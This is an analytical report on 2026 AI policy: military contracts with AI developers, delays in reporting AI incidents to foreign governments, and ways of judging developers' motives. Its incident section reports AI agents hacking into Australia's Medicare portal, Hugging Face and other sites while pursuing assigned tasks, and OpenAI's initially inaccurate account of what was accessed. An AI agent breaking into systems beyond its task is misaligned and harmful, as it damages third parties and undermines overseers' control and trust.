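OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems within hours of the break with Anthropic. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said that the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing, and that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and involve employees with security clearance. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was describing a rival's deal on the day his own company lost its place with the Pentagon.

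OpenAI's national security principles of 8 July 2026 sound stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and also rule out mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions. The principles add that a company's role is "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". The description of the contract limits is OpenAI's own summary, so the contracts matter more where the two differ.

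Less is public about the other two companies that received $200 million agreements in 2025. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful operations. Hegseth's January order makes both reports plausible because it required an any-lawful-use clause in new contracts.

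| Developer | Who decides whether a use is allowed | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, under its 2025 terms | The contract bans the use, and an exception needs Anthropic's consent | The department; Anthropic cannot see how it uses Claude |
| OpenAI | Mainly the department, applying the rules named in the contract | The department, and OpenAI as far as its safeguards and cleared staff allow |
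| Google, as reported | The department | Not known |
| xAI, as reported | The department | Not known |

Who decides whether a use is acceptable can affect the outcome. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the phone location records of a million Americans and asks a model to list everyone who attended certain protests. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the agency's lawyers would check whether any law forbids the analysis and might find none. Under Anthropic's terms, the analysis would probably count as mass surveillance even if it were legal. If a company's contract defined surveillance by reference to existing law, the company could announce a ban on mass surveillance and still have no grounds to object to the analysis.

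Exceptions to usage limits are another source of conflict. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage limits. But an officer who had to call the company for permission during an attack would have good reason to see the requirement as a veto.

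Compliance is hard to check under any of these terms. Anthropic's military limits were only contractual, because the company could neither see the department's prompts nor block them, so it depended on the department's honesty. Training a model to refuse is the easiest limit to enforce, because it works without anyone watching. Since the D.C. Circuit ruling, it is also the riskiest for a company to adopt, because such training can itself be a reason to exclude the supplier.

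### Pressure from staff

Employees at several companies supported Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a supporting brief from OpenAI and Google employees, writing in their personal capacities. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of the technology. Their employers were competing for the work Anthropic had lost, so the employees were arguing against their companies' short-term commercial interest.

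Google has faced such pressure for longer than the other developers. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should cooperate on national security.

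The dispute also extends to Britain, where DeepMind is based. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised the founders that the military would not use their technology. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, as TIME reported that August. The letter linked to reporting on Google's cloud contract with Israel, but the signatories wrote that their concern was not about any particular conflict. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff were trying to join a union, partly because Google had dropped its promise on weapons.

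These employees are subject to British labour law, which protects workers who join a union or take part in a lawful strike. They have no vote in American elections, and the contracts they object to are between Google or its parent and other governments. Their main leverage is their work on Google's models, because the company would struggle to replace it quickly. They do not represent Britain's national interest, since the British government is a close military ally of the United States and may want its own forces to use the same technology.

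The 2018 protest probably influenced Google, since the company ended a contract it could have kept. The DeepMind letter had no comparable result, and nine months later Google withdrew its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Staff may have had less influence the second time because fewer of them signed, or because defence work had become more valuable and more widely accepted in the industry. Resignations by researchers essential to the next model would be a stronger test of staff influence than a petition.

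### Who should set the limits

The government's argument rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's founders. Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. If each supplier added its own moral rules, an operation that depended on five suppliers could fail because one objected. Michael welcomed the September ruling, saying that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Amodei accepted much of this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

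The argument's weakness is the word "lawful". The executive usually decides whether its own secret operations are legal, and courts may never review them. Surveillance laws also predate models that can read millions of records cheaply. Elected legislators could close these gaps, but until they do, an all-lawful-uses clause lets the government benefit from them.

One argument for Anthropic's position is that a manufacturer knows its product, and if it believes the product will fail in some conditions, it has good reason not to sell it for them. A mistake by an autonomous weapon can kill people. Sellers in a free economy can also decline work for moral reasons. Declining does not stop the government from buying elsewhere, and Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors.

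That defence would be weaker if there were no other vendors. If only three companies made models good enough for some military task and all three refused it, their executives would in effect be setting national policy. The government would then have a stronger case for compelling them, though it should preferably do so under a law passed by Congress rather than through a deadline set at the end of a meeting. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, which would let elected representatives make some of the decisions now left to contracts.

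The two arguments conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. Lin agreed that the department may choose its suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to leave, so the government could set military policy and the company could refuse to take part. The remaining dispute was whether the government could also punish the company for refusing. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) adds that retaliation for refusing to be complicit is not automatically retaliation for speech, so a punishment could be unfair without violating the constitutional right Anthropic relied on.

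### The price of refusal

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of its revenue. Anthropic told Lin that the wider bans, if they stood, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

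These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had reason to make them large. In October it said the blacklisting had cost it billions, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government pointed to the company's rapid growth as a sign that it had suffered little harm. Lin largely discounted this because most of the growth came after she suspended the bans. Anthropic has since expanded its sales to civilian agencies, so the lasting penalty is the loss of Defense Department work, including work through contractors. A smaller developer that depended on defence customers might not have survived until the first ruling.

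Claims about what other companies concluded from this are mostly conjecture. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment before signing its own contract. The timing fits, but OpenAI may have wanted the contract anyway, and such agreements usually take more than a few hours to negotiate. OpenAI's later decision to delay GPT-5.6 is also ambiguous evidence, because the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 was a more recent warning.

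There is better evidence that the case worried government contractors. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and feared similar treatment. CCIA, one of the groups that supported Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. Henderson described a contractor's choice as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". However, none of these groups named a company that had dropped a safety limit because of the case.

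More than four months after the government's break with Anthropic, however, OpenAI still publicly claimed in its principles to ban the same two uses while keeping its contract. The government may therefore tolerate limits as long as it decides how to apply them, or as long as the company avoids a public fight. Determining which explanation is right would require the full contracts, or a case in which a developer told the Pentagon that a particular use violated its limits.

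## Judging how incidents are reported to foreign governments

When an AI model breaks into a foreign government's computers, that government may find out only if the developer tells it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI took almost three months to report it. A good way to judge such a delay is to work out who knew about the breach at each stage.

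### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the company's usual safeguards. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI says the model should have used published statistics. Instead, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server and retrieved internal files.

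On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened, in Australian time:

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. (still 18 June in San Francisco): the agent breaks into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach during a review of billions of past runs.
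- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms the flaw, informs the country's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

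Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it and at least 29 more to tell the government, which told the public 14 days later.

Weak monitoring on both sides explains the first 54 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

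OpenAI was responsible for the next 29 days. Kwon told the hearing that its response "was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that it was better to warn with partial information. The warning was inaccurate despite the extra time. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But in its later public statement, according to IT-Online, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

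In the last 14 days, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A government may need time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but it also has a political interest in controlling bad news.

The government's first public account was incomplete too. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agents' contact with three other official websites seemed "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. They had also tried and failed to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency.

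### Consequences in Australia

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, though the full report remains secret. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them. One is for the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Others propose legal protections for developers that report promptly and a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government also plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

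OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but no court is known to have ruled on this. The Australian Federal Police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, as the victim, could have reported one itself, so the lack of a prosecution is weak evidence that the breach was legal.

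### Delays in five cases

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that AI agents had made crude hacking attempts on two other government websites, those of Library and Archives Canada and the US Department of Education. The Department of Education's site received more than 200,000 requests from agents looking for school statistics, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026). Neither government found any sign that the attempts had succeeded. Transluce said the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. LBC's *Rogue AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website* reports that OpenAI gave Canadian officials an initial briefing.

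The attack on Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models, was more serious. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had already announced the breach. OpenAI reported its part on 21 July, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*.

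Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The company told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

| Target | Incident | Developer's discovery | First party told | Public disclosure | Days from incident to first notice | Days from incident to disclosure |
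|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 24 September | 83 | 97 |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | | Canadian government, 28 September, by Transluce | 30 September | 123 | 125 |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | | The department, 25 September, by Transluce | 1 October | 100 | 106 |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | | 5 |
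| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | | | 30 July | | |

The table measures time from the first day of each incident. It lists the first party that the public record shows was told, so a developer may have privately informed someone sooner.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, but took at least 29 days even to notify Australia about the Medicare incident. The Hugging Face attack was much more severe, and the victim had already made it public, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. How quickly a developer discloses an incident that is already in the news is therefore a poor guide to how it handles one that nobody else has noticed.

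### Who has a right to be told

Several laws require developers to report incidents, but most of them cover only severe harm.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
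| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| US AI task force's statement, 9 October 2026 | The US government | None known |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Reading files on a statistics portal might not qualify, even if the portal were in France. The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter, because signatories such as OpenAI promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia.

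California's law covers incidents such as deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it probably fell outside the law.

President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. It is unclear which law, if any, makes this binding. But the administration had used its export powers against Anthropic in June, so a developer would have good reason to comply anyway.

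Australia had no comparable right to be notified. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to its parliament that they could choose whether to notify the government, though both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Canada and Britain also appear to have no law requiring notification. The EU and state laws do not require anyone to inform a non-EU country where the harm occurred.

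OpenAI published its own reporting rules on 16 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. It set no deadline for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify outsiders. OpenAI could therefore still take months to disclose a breach like the Australian one without breaking its rules.

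OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident. According to a Reuters report cited in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident. A law that let developers alone decide what counts as an incident would have the same weakness.

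### Whether home governments hear first

A developer might tell its home government about incidents before it tells foreign governments, to win political favour. The best available comparison is between the incidents at Australia's Medicare portal and the US Department of Education, which happened within about two days of each other. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, and Transluce told the American department 15 days later. If OpenAI's agents were responsible for both incidents, and the company had not already warned the department, the foreign government heard first.

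Both conditions are uncertain. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations by 25 September, and that newspapers named the US Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those affected. The dates when American agencies were notified are not public. The evidence therefore neither supports the political explanation nor rules it out.

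Other explanations for the Australian delay fit the record to different degrees.

**Uncertainty about what happened.** OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, which helps explain why it didn't find the breach until August. The size of the search is a weaker excuse for the 29-day delay that followed, because the company could have sent a short warning and corrected it later.

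ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, so OpenAI's lawyers may have urged caution in reporting the incident. The September email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had "identified", which sounds more like a researcher reporting a bug than a company admitting a break-in. But security teams often write this way, and no legal advice has become public. The Australian review's proposal to protect companies that report promptly would give them less legal reason to delay.

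Police sometimes ask a company to stay silent during an active investigation while they pursue a suspect. There is no sign of this here, since the Australian authorities did not yet know about the breach. OpenAI was still conducting its own review, but it could have continued that review after warning one victim.

Poor communication between OpenAI's security staff and its people who deal with governments is a more likely explanation for why it emailed a public inbox than a lack of contacts in Australia. The company had an Australian team, which the country's signals intelligence agency contacted on 16 September. Marles had also met Sam Altman about a week before the email, HeadTopics reports. OpenAI's security team already knew about the breach at the time of that meeting, although Altman may not have.

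OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a week before it emailed Services Australia, and news of the breach could have overshadowed the launch. The timing suggests a link between the launch and the delay, but no known document confirms one.

These explanations can overlap, and five cases involving at least two developers are too few to show how often each applies. Only the Medicare case has a date for every stage. The sample is also biased, because the public knows only about incidents that a developer, a victim or a researcher chose to reveal. The cases do show that a foreign government can remain uninformed for weeks after a developer discovers a breach.

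OpenAI could provide a much better test, since it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by early October. A list of the dates on which it discovered each incident and sent each notice would let readers compare how long American and foreign victims waited. If American organisations typically waited ten days after discovery and foreign ones 30, for incidents of similar severity, that would be evidence of favouritism, especially if OpenAI had equally good contacts in both groups.

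For later incidents, analysts will also have to allow for the task force's statement. OpenAI was already working on ways to report incidents to the US government in September, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If a developer now tells the US government first, it may be doing what its home government demanded. A long delay in telling the foreign victim would still need a separate explanation, because the developer could email the Australian government the same day.

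## Working out which interest drove a decision

Developers that limit a launch or keep a model from foreign testers often say they are acting in their home country's interest. The claim may be sincere, but it is easy to make and hard to disprove, because people disagree about what the national interest is. Better evidence is what the company gave up and what it did once nobody was pressing it.

### The national interest in lobbying

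In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compares what four companies proposed. The table's last column is an inference from each company's business.

| Company | Some of its requests | How they would also help the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted works; more countries with unlimited access to American chips | Lower legal costs, more training data, more foreign customers |
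| Google | Relief from state laws on frontier models; lighter export rules; in-depth testing only by a company's home government | Fewer limits on its cloud business abroad, fewer foreign demands for trade secrets |
| Microsoft | More countries with unlimited access; advanced chips only in data centres that Washington certifies as secure | More cloud sales, less competition from small data centres |
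| Anthropic | Stronger government testing; tighter controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |

OpenAI made the fullest argument that regulation would cause the United States to lose an AI race with China. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, counted 781 AI bills in American states and argued that such laws would benefit China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He wanted the federal government to override state laws on the safety of frontier models for companies that voluntarily worked with federal testers, and to protect those companies from liability. He also called fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, a matter of national security, writing that without it "the race for AI is effectively over".

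This is partly right, because California can do little to a laboratory in Hangzhou that has no American office. But the argument depends on how much state laws would slow OpenAI down, and the letter gave no estimate of that. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #11*, called the liability proposal incoherent. One can test the argument by asking whether the company would still want the measure if China were not a factor. OpenAI was already defending itself against copyright lawsuits, so it would have wanted the protection anyway.

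Anthropic (2025) also cited competition with China, but it asked the government to keep its AI testing institute and to stop Nvidia from selling the H20 chip there. It also said developers should be required to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. That June, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Dario Amodei opposed as "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Two American companies with similar products drew nearly opposite conclusions about regulation from the same rivalry, so an appeal to the race with China is weak evidence of which policy would serve the country.

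A company's account of the national interest can also change with its business. Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) argued that wide use of American open models was good for both the economy and security. By April 2026, Meta's main model was closed. Models had become more dangerous by then, which might justify the change, but Meta's commercial plans had also changed.

Google's request that only the home government do in-depth testing resembles what the White House asked of OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. There is no evidence that Google's request led to that policy, and Google itself gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 after making the request.

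Public praise for a government's policy is even weaker evidence than lobbying. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described the executive order of 2 June 2026 as an important step. They may have praised it because they liked it or because they feared the administration, which forced two of Anthropic's models off the market ten days later.

### Research on the race argument

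In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this belief makes sense only under three assumptions, and disputes each of them.

- A lead in AI lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
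- Rules slow developers down a great deal. Abiri cites evidence that well-designed rules can encourage innovation.
- A country that gets ahead without safeguards is safer. Abiri replies that weak safeguards also help attackers and terrorists.

The figures on the gap can support either side, because if a lead lasts only months, it is a poor reason to give up safety rules permanently, but even a short delay could lose it. Much of the evidence on innovation comes from environmental regulation, which limits its relevance because a car factory may respond to rules differently from an AI laboratory. Abiri's reply to the last assumption is the most convincing. The US government acted against Fable 5 after learning of a weakness in its safeguards, so it evidently did not believe that a faster release always made the country safer.

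In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how such arguments reach legislators by analysing six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Their accounts of AI supported particular kinds of regulation and made the alternatives look infeasible or even "anti-American". The hearings all came from one subcommittee, so they may not represent Congress as a whole.

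Neither work shows that company executives disbelieve what they say. According to Abiri, the race argument survives because it suits technology companies and politicians. That may explain why it is popular, but people often sincerely believe what is convenient for them.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 the leading American developers began to argue for caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He proposed three steps:

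1. Each developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also supported Amodei. But Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this would give up sales but could keep building more powerful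 models in private.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. The charge had some basis, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and prevent Beijing from overtaking the United States. Both sides treated the proposal as a threat to their own country's position.

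The White House was now arguing that caution would lose the race, while two of the companies that had invoked the race in 2025 wanted to slow down. OpenAI's change of position is consistent with two explanations. It may never have fully believed its earlier argument, or it may have changed its mind because its own agents had broken into other organisations' systems by September.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It did not commit them to slowing down, so Trump could support it without changing his view of the race. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates (CNA, 2026).

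| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from entering systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; aim for a first board committee review of compliance |

These steps may improve safety, but meeting the deadlines would reveal little about motive. An auditor costs a large developer very little, and signing pleases the White House and may weaken the case for a binding law. If an auditor publicly criticised a company and the company then delayed a profitable model, that would reveal more.

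### Safety warnings and cheap rivals

Some critics think developers warn about safety to protect themselves from cheaper competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models in September 2026. Open-weight models are also often much cheaper to use. In July, Axios had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American officials about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

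Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found the timing of the calls to slow down "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". But both critics also thought the companies' worries about safety were real, and a company can be right about a danger even if it profits from the remedy.

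The timing only partly fits the charge. Amodei asked the Senate for regulation in 2023, before Chinese open-weight models were serious competition. But his call for a slowdown was new. He wrote in September that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to learn much from. His record is therefore better evidence that he is sincere about regulation than that he is sincere about slowing down.

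It also helps to ask whom each measure in a proposal would burden. Embedded evaluators burden Anthropic, while chip controls burden its Chinese competitors and Nvidia. If all the leading developers slowed down together, each would keep its place relative to the others, and Amodei wrote that this need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". His support for chip controls and a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence of sacrifice. A company's decision to slow down alone is much stronger evidence.

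Anthropic did so in November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements, including a limit on how quickly AI may be used to build its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he wanted a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version for its own models, with an exception for safety research. It had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. These details come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to the company and so unlikely to flatter it.

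Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. How much the six-week delay hurt Anthropic depends on how far ahead it was. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, but little more than a tenth of a 12-month lead. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. The company could serve paying customers with computing power it had reserved for training. It wanted some of the time to protect the new model's weights from theft, which also protects a valuable asset. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto mentions that some readers took the September essay for marketing. But delaying the next product is expensive marketing, since it gives investors a reason to expect slower growth.

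OpenAI also gave up sales when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but it began selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it probably lost only weeks of revenue. The cancellation supports its claim to care about safety, although a model that broke into customers' systems could have cost it more in lawsuits and lost business than the delay did. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers Anthropic's record mixed, because it made some costly choices for safety, put business first in others, and made some because outsiders forced it to.

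Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected instead that Amodei's plan depends on trustworthy regulators and that large developers would use their many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. A law that applied only to frontier developers would exempt a small start-up like his, but it could deter one that wanted to train a frontier model. Anthropic's willingness to accept a delay itself does not resolve this objection, because a sincere company can still propose a law that protects it from competition.

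### A method for weighing reasons

To apply the reasoning above routinely, an analyst can list rival explanations for a decision, including mundane ones such as an unfinished product or a chip shortage, and then work out what each predicts that the others do not. The table does this for Anthropic's November delay.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about safety | Anthropic slows down even if its rivals do not | It delayed training while Google kept releasing models |
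| Protection from cheap rivals | Anthropic seeks rules that hurt others more than itself | Mixed: chip controls would, embedded evaluators would not |
| Marketing before the share sale | The restraint ends soon after the sale | Too early to know |
| Government pressure | Other developers under the same pressure also delay | Google did not, and Trump opposed slowing down |

Evidence that every explanation predicts can't show which one is right. For example, Common Dreams reports that some critics thought Amodei's plan was too weak because it stopped short of a ban. A sincere chief executive who believes safe AI is possible would stop short of a ban, but so would one who only wanted to protect his business.

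Comparing companies that face the same demand is especially useful, because any difference in their responses must come from the companies or their circumstances. The Pentagon wanted several developers to allow any lawful use of their models, and Anthropic gave up its place in defence work while others reportedly accepted. The comparison fails if the demands differed, as with the order to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI in June 2026.

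A sacrifice is good evidence of a company's motives only if it is large compared with what the company might have gained. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers cost it only a little revenue, and the goodwill it earned in Washington may have been worth more. Sacrifices a company makes in private, or before it knows anyone will notice, are stronger evidence than those it announces.

The last check is whether the company changes its behavior when the pressure ends. If it returns to its earlier practice, the pressure was probably the cause. If it keeps the new practice, it probably had reasons of its own, though it might fear that the pressure will return. After the White House reportedly withdrew its request to keep new models from UK AISI, OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests OpenAI had no lasting objection to British testing.

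### GPT-5.6 with numbers

An analyst can use numbers to estimate how much each piece of evidence matters. OpenAI said it began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The preview had three plausible main causes: government pressure, the company's own caution, and commercial staging, such as a gradual launch to save computing power. The analyst might start by treating these as equally likely.

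The analyst then estimates the likelihood of each piece of evidence, which is how probable that evidence would be if a given cause were the true one. The likelihoods below are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| Main cause | OpenAI says it had planned an open launch | General release straight after clearance | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government pressure | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | about 90% |
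| Company caution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | about 3% |
| Commercial staging | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | about 6% |

A company under pressure from officials would probably say that it had wanted an open launch, but it might keep quiet to avoid offending them, so the likelihood is 0.8 rather than 1. A cautious company would seldom say this about a launch it had chosen to limit. A company short of computing power might say it to blame the government, so the likelihood under commercial staging is 0.2.

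The second column of likelihoods concerns timing. OpenAI made the model generally available about a day after its reported clearance. That timing is likely if pressure drove the decision. If OpenAI had instead been waiting for its own safety tests or for more computing power, a release so soon after clearance would have been a coincidence.

The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. The analyst multiplies the two likelihoods in each row and divides the product by the sum of all three products, which is 0.62. For government pressure, 0.56 ÷ 0.62 is about 90 per cent. Because of rounding, the percentages do not add up to exactly 100.

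Someone who began by doubting the government's influence would get a less certain answer. If they initially gave government pressure a 10 per cent probability and the other two causes 45 per cent each, the evidence would raise the probability of government pressure to about 67 per cent, still making it the most likely explanation.

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the cause. If the analyst already knew the true cause, learning that OpenAI had claimed to want an open launch should not change the expected timing of the release. This assumption may fail if OpenAI was short of computing power and used the request as an excuse, because it would then have had reason to time the release to match its story. The likelihood of a prompt release under commercial staging might then be 0.6 instead of 0.2. The probability of government pressure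 would fall to 80 per cent, and that of commercial staging would rise to about 17 per cent.

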